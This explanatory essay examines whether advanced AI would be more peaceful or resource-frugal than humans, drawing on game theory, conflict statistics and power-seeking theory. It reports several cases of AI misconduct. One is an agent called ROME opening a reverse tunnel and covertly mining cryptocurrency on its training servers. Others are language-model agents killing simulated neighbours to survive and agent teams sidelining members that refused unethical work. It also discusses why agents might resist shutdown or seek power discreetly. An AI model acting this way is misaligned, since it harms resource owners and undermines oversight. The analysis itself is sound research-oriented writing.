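# Would advanced AI systems reduce or increase conflict and resource use?

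## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things that people normally need intelligence to do, such as writing, planning or negotiating. Several scientists and philosophers have claimed that advanced AI systems would be more peaceful and cooperative than humans and would do less harm to the environment. The claim covers both conflict and resource use, which researchers usually study separately. Conflict is coercive or destructive action by one party against another, whether or not it benefits the party that starts it. Resource use is the energy and materials that an activity consumes.

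Four arguments support the claim. The first is that machines lack the aggression that humans evolved. The philosopher Eric Dietrich makes this argument in *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), as do Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. The second is that machines would bargain better than people do, perhaps well enough to solve every global coordination problem. Allan Dafoe, who helped found the Cooperative AI Foundation, named this the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" in an interview with 80,000 Hours, though he doubts it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Third, James Lovelock, the originator of Gaia theory, argued in Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020) that electronic beings would keep the peace because they would depend on a living planet to stay cool. Fourth,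 Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X, argues in Info-Tech Research Group's *Ex-Google Officer on AI, Capitalism, and the Future of Humanity* that greater intelligence leads to less waste of resources and lives.

Some of these arguments could be right and others wrong. A machine with no aggression could still negotiate badly, and one that uses few resources could still be dangerous.

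### From language model to agent

Most AI systems that now act with any independence are built on a language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict and produce more of it. A language model by itself only produces replies. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, and turning a language model into one is fairly simple. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) describe in *Aligning AI Teams* how this works in the software they wrote to run groups of agents. The developer gives the model a role, set out in standing instructions called a system prompt, along with a first task and tools for actions such as editing files, running code or sending messages. A surrounding program passes the task to the model. If the model's reply includes a tool request, the program runs the tool and returns the result, and the model replies again.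 The loop stops when a reply contains no tool request, and a new message or task restarts it.

This loop does not alter the model, so the same model can run as a hospital assistant in the morning and a trader in the afternoon. Small changes in the instructions may also change what it does, so Srinivasan and colleagues tested each model alone under two sets of instructions, one plain and one with two extra sentences about responsibility for safety. They took the range between the two results as the model's reference behaviour. A claim about how "an AI" tends to act is therefore about a model together with its role and tools.

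AI systems can also be copied, another feature with no human parallel. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers can spread the high cost of training a system over millions of running instances. Every copy has the same tendencies, good or bad.

### Three levels

The claim can be true or false at each of three levels. The lowest is a single system's disposition, meaning what it tends to do in a given situation. The second is the outcome when many systems interact. The third is the systems' total effect on the world, measured in deaths or exajoules, compared with a world without them.

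Imagine an agent that looks up prices on a shared server. It sends ten requests a minute, and if a request fails, it waits exactly one minute before trying again. The server can answer 6,000 requests a minute, so one such agent barely adds to its load. Now suppose a thousand customers each start a copy. In the first minute, 10,000 requests arrive and 4,000 fail. In the second, those 4,000 return along with 10,000 new ones, and 8,000 of the 14,000 fail. In the third, 12,000 of 18,000 fail, although no agent has broken a rule or tried to harm another.

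But if the server's owner capped every customer at six requests a minute, a thousand greedy agents would share it without trouble. If the owner instead bought a second server, the agents would be polite and the interaction would go smoothly, but the electricity bill would double, and whether the world was better off would depend on how useful the price checks were. Such sharing is already ordinary. *Worse Together* (2026) observes that different users' agents now share computing clusters and the queues through which programmers' changes enter a common body of code.

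Experiments have shown that the first two levels can differ in less tidy settings. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave twelve business tasks that each raised an ethical problem to single agents and to teams of agents running on the same model. The teams did better on the business goals but worse on the developer's published rules of conduct. In the ten consulting tasks, graders scored proposals for ethics from 1 to 7, and with Anthropic's model Opus 4.1 the single agent scored 2.92 points higher. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused the job more often. When some agents in a team refused, the others stopped writing to them and carried on. Among proposals that did take on the job, the gap was still 2.27 points.

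In one task that Srinivasan and colleagues studied, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. They had a target for cases caught and a limit on cost, and could not meet both. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team of nine agents than for a single agent. The agents in the team mostly kept to their assigned parts, and none was responsible for checking that the program as a whole was safe. When the researchers had one agent write down the safety requirements and made another responsible for meeting them, the gap closed without any change to the model.

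These studies concern corner-cutting in cooperative teams, which is quite different from war or overfishing. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), which draws on several studies of this kind, adds that none of them establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned, meaning that they behaved as intended, before they met. Still, the studies are enough to show that one cannot test a single agent, find it gentle, and conclude that a population of such agents will be gentle. Hammond and colleagues argue that this would hold even with perfect alignment, because agents faithful to different people inherit any quarrels those people have.

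Dafoe makes a useful cut within the lowest level. A cooperative disposition is niceness, a readiness to be generous. Cooperative skill is the ability to find and secure a deal that leaves both sides better off. He grants that today's language models are nice, and considers it an open question how skilled they are. (One can also divide the middle level, as *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) does, into local rules of interaction, the shape of groups, and the behaviour of whole populations.)

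### The prisoner's dilemma and the shared stock

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains how sensible decisions can together produce a bad result. Its best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two agents, A and B, work for rival firms and share one computer for one night. Each can hold back and run only its urgent jobs, or grab as much of the computer as it can. The table shows the value of the work each agent gets done, with A's figure first.

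| | B holds back | B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A grabs** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 5 by grabbing. If B grabs, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by grabbing. So A does better by grabbing, whatever B does, and the same goes for B. Both grab and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

The outcome in which both agents grab is the only Nash equilibrium in this table, meaning the only combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing its own choice alone. From the box with 3 and 3, either agent gains 2 by switching to grabbing, and in the two boxes where one agent gets 0, that agent gains 1 by switching. Dafoe describes the game as the standard example of a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because a party will have reason to break it and cannot bind itself beforehand. Greater intelligence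 helps only if it lets the players change the game, for instance by making a promise they cannot break, because within the game a cleverer player just reaches the same answer faster.

Disposition can also change the game. Suppose that each agent adds to its own points a fraction *w* of the other's. Against a partner that holds back, holding back is now worth 3 + 3*w* and grabbing is worth 5, so holding back is better only if *w* is above two thirds. Against a partner that grabs, holding back is worth 5*w* and grabbing is worth 1 + *w*, so holding back is better if *w* is above one quarter. Two agents will therefore both hold back if *w* is above two thirds, and both will still grab if it is below one quarter. In between, if neither chooses at random, the game settles with one agent grabbing and the other holding back. A moderately kind machine may thus exploit its partner or be exploited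 by it, and how much kindness is enough to prevent this depends on the payoffs.

With more players and a longer horizon, the same problem becomes that of a common-pool resource, a stock that many users can draw on and that each withdrawal depletes for the others. Suppose a pond holds at most 100 fish, and the fish left at nightfall double by morning. Five users can each take ten fish a day indefinitely, because the 50 that remain become 100 again. Their combined catch of 50 a day is the maximum sustainable yield, the most that users can take each period without shrinking the stock. If one user takes twelve, the pond has 96 fish the next morning. To restore it, the group must catch four fewer that day, and if they share the cut equally, the user who took two extra fish gives up less than one. All five face the same temptation. If they all take twelve a day, the pond has 80 fish on the second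 morning and 40 on the third, and they catch the last of them that day. They catch 160 fish in total, fewer than the 200 they would have caught in four days by taking ten each.

AI agents can take the place of human users of a shared resource. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) examines several agents that draw on a common energy reserve. It attributes the failure to the accumulated effect of their withdrawals, even though each withdrawal may meet immediate demand.

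### The human baseline

"More peaceful than humans" is a comparison, so it needs a figure for humans. The usual source for armed conflict is the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), whose series begins in 1946. *UCDP: record number of conflicts between states* (Uppsala University, 2026) reports that organised violence killed around 244,600 people in 2025. About 76,500 of them died in one-sided violence against civilians, and 14,500 in fighting between non-state groups such as drug cartels. The remaining roughly 153,600 died in conflicts that involved at least one state, most of them in the war between Russia and Ukraine. There were 65 such conflicts, the most on record, and eight were between states.

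The human baseline also changes from year to year. Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026) puts the toll for 2024 at 187,000, so it rose by almost a third in a single year. The article also mentions the psychologist Steven Pinker's argument that humanity is becoming less violent, which anthropologists dispute. An AI system that matched "the human level" of one year might be well above or below that of another.

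The figure for energy is steadier. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), the world's total energy supply grew 1.7% in 2025 to more than 600 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules), and 86% of it came from fossil fuels. That is about 2,300 watts for each of some 8.2 billion people, or roughly the power of an electric kettle running continuously. Demand has grown six-fold in 75 years, while the world economy has grown 14-fold. The 600 exajoules are primary energy, which is energy as it enters the economy, before conversion losses. Roughly two thirds of the energy in fossil fuels is lost in combustion, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy in 2025* (2026). Comparing the electricity use of computers directly with the 600 exajoules therefore makes their share look smaller than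 it is.

A fair comparison between humans and AI systems would hold at least four things fixed: stakes, power, numbers and opportunity. The stakes should be alike because losing points in a laboratory game matters less than losing territory. Power should be alike because a chatbot that has never had artillery does not show restraint by not shelling cities. Numbers matter because humans do most of their killing in organised groups, and because it is unclear whether to count models, copies or hours of running time on the machine side. Opportunity means how often a party is in a position to gain from using force.

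It is easy to underrate how much the number of opportunities for violence matters when comparing death rates. Organised violence killed about 3 in every 100,000 people in 2025. If an AI system had to beat that rate, a few thousand peaceful trials would prove very little. By a common statistical rule of thumb, we would need about 100,000 person-years of comparable exposure without a death to be reasonably confident that the system's rate was lower, and no laboratory has run such a test.

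It can also be unclear whether to attribute an event to people or to AI. When an army uses an AI system to pick targets, the deaths count as human conflict. The electricity AI uses is likewise already part of the 600 exajoules, because people ordered the work. AI systems lower the total only where they replace something people would have done that caused more harm or used more energy.

### What the evidence can reach

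The claim is about systems more capable than today's, so all the evidence on it is indirect. Theory applies most widely. The reasoning that leads two agents to payoffs of 1 and 1 assumes nothing about their intelligence except that they can read the table, so it will hold for any future system that has those payoffs and cannot bind itself. Whether future systems will be in that position is a factual question that theory cannot answer.

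Simulations put existing models into invented situations, such as a military crisis or a fishery. Researchers can control them closely, running the same crisis a hundred times and changing one detail, but results for one model may not carry over to its successor. On the tasks that Srinivasan and colleagues set, Mythos Preview showed the widest gap between team and single agent of any model on one task and the narrowest on another, so the results show no consistent trend from which to predict how later models will perform. Tests also don't reproduce the world in which a system will work. *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, argues that releasing an AI system changes its surroundings, so the data developers used to train and test it no longer describe them. Hammond and colleagues call for studies of how well simulations match real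 deployments.

Deployed systems have real stakes and real opponents. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced agents as rare and often confined to controlled places such as automated warehouses. That is changing quickly. *Worse Together* cites a projection that a single coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, will write over 20% of the public changes on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, by the end of 2026. The record of deployed systems covers only jobs that people were willing to give to a machine and incidents that people noticed, so it is probably a better guide to how things go wrong than to how often they do.

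Resource accounts, such as electricity readings and inventories of materials, are the most solid evidence about the third level and the least informative about the other two. They measure what was used, so an analyst who wants to know what AI added or saved must also estimate what would have happened without it. That estimate is usually the weakest number in the calculation. The accounts give a starting figure for the energy per task of a system much more capable than today's, but they don't show how far that figure will fall or how many more tasks people will then want done.

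## Whether machines would lack motives to fight and accumulate

The argument from evolution starts from the origin of human aggression. It has five steps.

1. Humans fight and dominate one another because natural selection gave them drives to do so.
2. Intelligence does not produce such drives by itself.
3. AI systems did not come about through natural selection.
4. AI systems will therefore have no drive to fight or dominate, unless somebody builds one in.
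5. AI systems will therefore be more peaceful than humans.

LeCun, a computer scientist, and Zador, a neuroscientist, argue in a Scientific American essay that intelligence does not itself produce drives. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. They think people confuse intelligence with drives because, among our primate ancestors, clever individuals gained rank and left more offspring. Among Asian elephants, another intelligent species, females form close cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while males, who are presumably just as intelligent, often fight over mates. LeCun and Zador conclude that the urge to dominate is more closely linked to testosterone than to intelligence.

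In *Homo sapiens 2.0*, Dietrich argues that evolution left people "morally bounded" by strong preferences for their kin, their own group and mating. The preference for one's group matters most for war. Groups whose members cooperated did better, and where groups competed, evolution also produced hostility to outsiders. Dietrich does not expect education to remove it. He proposes that people build machines without these preferences and then let humanity die out.

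Dietrich thinks machines must have sympathy as well as lack the bad drives, whereas LeCun and Zador think leaving out the drives is enough. He expects machines to reach sympathy by what he calls the Copernican turn: I matter, others are beings like me, so they matter too. He argues that a machine able to make this turn would extend it to everyone at once, and adds that "it follows that they wouldn't kill us". This inference is weak, because a machine might understand that people have hopes and pains without caring about them, and Dietrich himself points out that there are plenty of intelligent evil people. Sympathy for all living things also doesn't protect humans in particular. Dietrich argues from concern for living things that humans should disappear, and a machine convinced by his argument would have some reason to help bring that about.

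In a newer version of the argument, people would give up power but not die out. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposes that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, because they could be more virtuous than people as well as cleverer and faster. The case for their virtue again rests on their origin, since developers build AI systems "with moral directives in mind", whereas evolution had no moral aim.

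That assumes the systems adopt their directives. The post sets six conditions for a handover: strong evidence that the systems are not scheming, skill at moral philosophy, willingness to revise their values, stable preferences, enough intelligence for the decisions in question, and a proven record on lower-stakes ones. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that current systems lack stable preferences. The argument therefore applies only to machines that meet these conditions.

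Even if the first four steps are right, the fifth also assumes that only an inborn drive would give a machine a reason to fight. But wanting what someone else has can be a reason too, as it is for a burglar who robs a house without being angry with its owner.

### Why most goals favour resources

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 gave the main reply to the evolutionary argument. They argued that whatever an agent's final goal is, pursuing certain other goals, called instrumental goals, will usually help the agent achieve it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives Bostrom's list: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals intact, better thinking, better technology, and resources. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will converge on such a list.

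*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the argument, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". A robot whose only goal is to deliver coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off on the way, even if it has no fear of death. LeCun and Zador write that intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it. Omohundro and Bostrom can agree, because on their view those goals are enough to give a machine such motives.

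How much an agent would accumulate depends on its goal. An agent might have a task that fails half the time on one server, a quarter of the time on two, an eighth on three, and so on. The first server adds 50 percentage points to its chance of success, but the tenth adds only about a tenth of a point. If the agent treats taking a server from other users as being as bad as losing one percentage point of success, it stops at six. If it gives no weight to their loss, it always has some reason to take another, though a smaller one each time.

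By contrast, an agent that aims to earn as much money as possible may gain as much from its thousandth server as from its first. If each server's earnings outweigh the harm the agent thinks it does to others, mild concern about that harm will never stop the agent from adding more. Instrumental reasoning is therefore most dangerous when the goal can never be fully met and the agent cares little about others.

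### The theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this reasoning in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the agent's world as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy yields at least as much total reward as any other.

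Here is a small world of this kind.

| First move | Where it leads | Possible end points |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Straight to shutdown | Off |
| Right | To a junction with three doors | A, B or C |

The agent stays at its end point for good, so if it is patient, only the reward there matters. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four end points. In six of them, the 4 is at "Off", so the agent does best to go left. In the other 18, the 4 is behind one of the doors, so the agent does best to go right. Staying in operation is therefore the best choice under three quarters of these assignments, although none of them rewards survival itself.

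The general proof uses the same kind of shuffling. If a set of rewards favours going left, swapping the reward of "Off" with that of A produces a set that favours going right. Each shuffle that favours left is therefore paired with a different one that favours right, so at most half of the shuffles can favour left. Turner and colleagues use "most" to mean that, for any starting rewards, at least as many of their shuffles favour the branch with more options as favour the other.

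They also define power. Roughly, the power of a state is how well the agent can do from there on average, over many possible rewards. In symbols, it is

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

where *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s* now, *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards, E is the average over the possible rewards, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values each step relative to the one before. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, "Off" has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three.

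When γ is 0, the agent cares only about the next state, and with random rewards left and right are equally likely to be better. The tendency to prefer more options appears as the agent looks further ahead. We should therefore expect it more in systems that plan over long periods than in those that answer one question at a time.

Turner and colleagues apply the result to Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts hunt the player. Dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open. For most rewards, the player would therefore do best to avoid the ghosts, even if the reward has nothing to do with the game's usual score. In another example, a robot crosses a room containing a vase. Breaking the vase removes options, so the robot tends not to break it straight away. Keeping options open can thus mean leaving things intact, and the same reasoning would give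 an agent some reason to leave a forest standing until it knew what it wanted the land for.

The theorem does not cover conflict. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power takes power away from other agents. They also construct a world in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. Their proofs bear more directly on resistance to shutdown than on war.

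### From what helps to what an agent does

The theorem assumes that the agent acts optimally. Real systems do not, but this is a fairly mild problem because *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the result to policies within a fixed margin of the optimum. In the small world above, even an agent that chose at random among all the end points it considered good enough would go right in three quarters of cases, averaged over the shuffles.

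The assumption of random rewards is a bigger problem. A developer who wants a system to shut down on request can put the highest reward on "Off". Only six of the 24 orders do so, but that doesn't matter because she isn't choosing at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but think it may be hard to find ones that avoid harmful power-seeking. *The Veto Variable* summarises a related objection from the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow that randomly chosen desires produce only biases towards certain choices, not guarantees. Moreover, training strengthens behaviour that scored well, but the resulting system may pursue something other than the score.

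The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that an agent may not pursue power even if power would help it reach its goals. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, for example, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He finds that the leading arguments do not establish the still stronger claim that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

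Supporters of that third claim point to systems that learned the wrong goal. In one case Thorstad discusses, an agent trained to harvest trees where they were plentiful learned to chop as fast as it could, and it deforested new environments. He replies that such agents were very simple, and that a language model trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge is much less likely to make this kind of mistake. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

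This is weak evidence about agents, because the atrocity was explicit in the question and the model gave up nothing by refusing. When an agent is in the middle of a long task, harmful options aren't labeled as harmful, and the agent may have to give up part of the task to avoid them.

Thorstad's distinction is sound, but it weakens claims about conflict less than claims about catastrophe, because ordinary conflict doesn't require anyone to want to rule the world. People who object to robbing banks still go to court over property boundaries and strike over pay, and Thorstad himself writes that he very much hopes to receive his monthly salary. Two AI agents with equally ordinary wants could easily clash over the same computing cluster.

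So the argument supports only a tendency to seek power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but concedes that in many situations an agent's options cannot be ranked by any relevant notion of power, so the tendency does not help predict what the agent will do. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular system has such a tendency and how strong it is.

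### Motives from human text and from the market

Although language models did not evolve, they learn from the writing of people who did. That writing is full of characters who fear death, hoard food, make threats and take revenge. To predict how a story about a cornered man continues, a model has to learn what cornered men do. If a developer puts the model in a similar position as an agent, it may do the same, even without anger. The training text also contains a great deal of law, apology and sharing that a model can draw on, which is why Thorstad expects language models to understand morality well.

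In 2007, Dietrich suggested working out the algorithms of the human mind and then removing at least some of the parts behind our worst behaviour. Developers now do a rough version of this, first training a model on human text and then training it further to behave well. But the later training can also make a model's behaviour worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* reports a finding that language models trained to maximise their reward in games took the most power-seeking actions. It also warns that simply penalising power-seeking wherever somebody sees it may teach a model to seek power discreetly, because seeking power often produces results that earn reward.

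The other source of motive is selection. Natural selection can act on anything, living or not, that copies itself or is copied, varies, and spreads at different rates because of that variation. Firms copy AI systems, alter them, keep the ones that win customers and drop the rest. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that such competition could produce selfish systems even if nobody set out to build them.

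A small advantage can let one kind of agent displace the others if it persists. Suppose that 1% of the agents in use are a variant slightly more prone to grab resources, and that the variant's numbers grow 10% faster each month than the others' because it gets its customers' work done sooner. It would make up about half of all agents after four years and about 99% after eight, even though no agent wants to spread. Bentham's Bulldog argues similarly that, over long periods, the values that last will be the ones that spread most efficiently unless there is a strong effort to steer them.

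This weakens the third step of the evolutionary argument, since AI systems may face a kind of selection from now on even if they escaped natural selection. The effect depends on who does the selecting. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, which are much tamer, and people who buy AI agents will probably drop one that steals from them, but they have less reason to drop one that jumps the queue on their behalf. Selection by customers should therefore produce systems that treat their own customers well, but it will favour restraint towards everyone else only where buyers, courts or regulators insist on it and can see what the systems do.

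### Agents that can starve

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested how language models behave when they can run out of energy. They adapted Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which simple agents gather resources on a grid. An agent uses one unit of energy to stay put and two to move, and dies if it runs out. Agents can also share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The instructions explain these rules but don't tell the agent to survive.

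In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. The researchers ran it with eight models, both with the plain instructions and with an added sentence telling the model that it was a player in a simulation game. In a separate test, they ordered an agent to collect a treasure beyond a poison zone and warned it that stepping on the poison would soon kill it. The table shows the share of trials in which each model took each action. The sharing figures come from the trials without the added sentence.

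| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy | Obeyed the order to cross poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
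| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

Masumori and Ikegami interpret these results as evidence that the models absorbed survival instincts from human text. Their own table doesn't support their further claim that larger models are more aggressive, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which they count among the larger models, never attacked.

The table also fits poorly with the idea of a single survival instinct. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbour in half the trials, apparently to live longer, but walked into the poison every time it was told to. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its energy away in most trials but usually refused to cross the poison. If one drive to survive explained both tests, the models most willing to kill to stay alive should also have been the most reluctant to enter the poison.

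Role-play explains some of this better. Stories about two starving strangers who are allowed to kill are familiar, and a model that continues one will sometimes have a stranger attack. One agent apologised to its victim in advance. When the extra sentence turned the story into a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17%. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the fall reveals a genuine instinct in the original version. It could equally show that the model follows whatever script the wording suggests. Role-play does not account for everything, however, because Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked just as often in the game.

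The models may also have been reading the instructions literally. The rules listed killing as an available action, and a model may take a listed action to be acceptable. In preliminary runs, the researchers replaced "attack and kill" with milder words and got similar behaviour, but the option was still on the list. The poison test is also ambiguous. An agent that refuses to step on the poison may be protecting itself, or, as in Russell's coffee example, it may have worked out that a dead agent brings back no treasure.

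The samples are also small. Masumori and Ikegami do not give the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six per condition. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one, and by a standard exact test a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. A model with no attacks in six trials could still have a true attack rate of almost 40%. The experiment is good evidence that some models from 2024 and 2025 would kill a simulated neighbour without being ordered to, but it does not reliably show which models are safe.

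### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

ROME is a language model trained to write and run code as an agent. Part of its training used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever scored well. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by ROME's developers, reports that a firewall at Alibaba Cloud flagged a burst of security violations from their training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach internal networks, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital coins, although nobody had given ROME mining as an option.

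The team first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The developers compared the firewall's timestamps with their own records and found that the strange traffic coincided with episodes when the agent was calling tools and running code. In one case the agent had opened a reverse tunnel, an outgoing connection that can give an outside machine a way in. In others it had diverted graphics processors from training to mining. The agent had not been told to do any of this, and its tasks did not require it.

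The developers give a first-hand account of an agent taking computing resources without permission, and they had little to gain from inventing it. They do not report how many mining episodes occurred, the rate per run or how much computing time was lost, so readers cannot estimate how common the behaviour is.

The cause is also unclear. The developers call the events "instrumental side effects" of training an agent to use tools, which suggests that mining served some goal, but it is hard to see which. ROME's coding tasks came with automatic tests of its work, and mining cryptocurrency does not help a program pass a test. The agent may have stumbled into mining through the trial and error of reinforcement learning. It may also have copied something from its training data, which included terminal sessions from developer forums. Or it may have run somebody else's code with a miner hidden inside.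 The developers' records show that the agent itself started the steps that led to the traffic. This counts against the last explanation but does not rule it out, because the agent could have started those steps by running an infected package. *Let It Flow* reports no test that would distinguish between these possibilities.

The reason for the mining matters a lot for predicting how future systems will behave, although the owner of the processors suffers the same loss in every case. If the mining was an accident of exploration, better training and tighter limits on network access should make it rare. If the agent had worked out that money is useful, more capable agents would mine more often and hide it better. The developers later built training examples in which an agent meets hidden security traps and takes the safe route, which would help more with accidental mining than with deliberate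 mining.

### What a machine without anger could still want

The evolutionary argument is partly right. A machine need not hate outsiders, crave status or hold grudges, and a party without grudges can drop a quarrel once it no longer benefits from it. If a model has learned to imitate such feelings from human text, developers can at least try to train them out. One cause of human conflict would then be weaker among machines, perhaps much weaker.

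Competition for the same thing is another cause of conflict, and it requires no feeling. Two agents that work for rival firms and need the same servers have opposed interests as soon as they receive their instructions. They may end up in a fight even if their goals give both a reason to avoid the damage. A machine also needs no motive of its own to take part in a war. LeCun and Zador accept that armies of superintelligent robots might one day fight a third world war, and they expect those robots to be under human command.

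## Why capable agents still fight

Two agents that want the same servers can divide them instead of fighting. Fighting destroys part of what both sides want, so both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division the fight would produce. The same is true of governments that want the same province, yet wars keep happening. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked what could stop two rational governments from finding a deal that both prefer to war. His answers do not depend on the governments being run by humans, so they also apply to AI systems.

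### The range of possible deals

Suppose A and B both claim a prize worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. A wins with probability *p*, and whoever wins, A loses cA and B loses cB from the fighting. On average, fighting gives A *p* − cA and gives B 1 − *p* − cB. A therefore prefers peace if its share is above *p* − cA, and B prefers peace if A's share is below *p* + cB. Fearon calls the interval between these limits, where both sides prefer peace, the bargaining range.

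If A's chance of winning, *p*, is 0.6 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whether or not it wins, then fighting is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. Both would prefer any deal that gives A a share between 0.5 and 0.7. The width of that range, 0.2, is the two sides' combined loss from fighting, so there is a deal both prefer whenever that loss is greater than zero.

The model measures the costs of war relative to the value of the prize, so they count as high when two parties have little to gain from each other, even if a war would do little damage. It also assumes that neither side prefers a gamble for the whole prize to a guaranteed share worth the same on average. Fearon finds this plausible for leaders who want to keep their territory and power, with Hitler as a possible exception. An AI agent could be another exception if its task rewarded only complete success. An agent whose job needs all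 the servers, for example, has no use for half of them.

Some prizes, such as a throne, cannot be divided. Fearon replies that the parties can usually add money or other issues to the deal, or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done to share out construction contracts. The political scientist Robert Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a war over an indivisible prize is already a lottery, because each side wins it with some probability. Both sides would do better to hold a lottery with the same odds and no damage, but they don't because the loser of the draw may refuse to accept the result.

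The argument also fails if one side enjoys the other's losses. If harming B were worth 0.25 to A, the 0.1 that A loses by fighting would become a gain of 0.15. A would then refuse any share below 0.75, while B would still concede no more than 0.7. A machine without spite would avoid this problem, which counts in favour of the evolutionary argument. But training could produce something similar to spite, for instance by scoring an agent on how far it finishes ahead of a rival.

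### Hidden strength

A and B may also disagree about who would win. Suppose A thinks its chance is 0.8, while B thinks A's chance is only 0.5. A will then refuse any share below 0.7, and B will offer A at most 0.6, so no share satisfies both. This happens when the gap between the two estimates is larger than the combined cost of fighting. Here the gap is 0.3 and the combined cost is 0.2.

Fearon considers three reasons for such a disagreement. Leaders may believe their own patriotic rhetoric. Analysts with the same facts may make different forecasts because war is complicated. Or each side may have private information about its own forces that the other cannot verify. Only private information can make fully rational parties disagree because, as the economist John Harsanyi argued, rational agents with the same information should arrive at the same probability. Better reasoning should therefore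 reduce disagreements that come from pride or confusion. It does less to reduce those that come from private information, although a cleverer party may guess more of what the other side knows.

Sharing the secrets would settle the disagreement, but each side has reasons to keep them. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan knew the Russian forces in the region well, and Russia underrated the Japanese army. Fearon argues that Japan could not have used what it knew to get a better deal, because the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. Russia refused to make real concessions, and Japan went to war.

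The hidden fact can also be how much a party minds fighting. Suppose both sides know that *p* is 0.6 and that war costs A 0.1, but only B knows its own cost. A believes B's cost is 0.3 with a probability of three quarters and 0.1 otherwise. If A demands 0.7, B gives in either way. If A demands 0.9, B gives in if its cost is 0.3 and fights if it is 0.1. A then gets 0.9 three times in four and 0.5 from war otherwise, an average of 0.8. This is more than the certain 0.7, so a rational A makes the larger demand and accepts a one in four chance of war.

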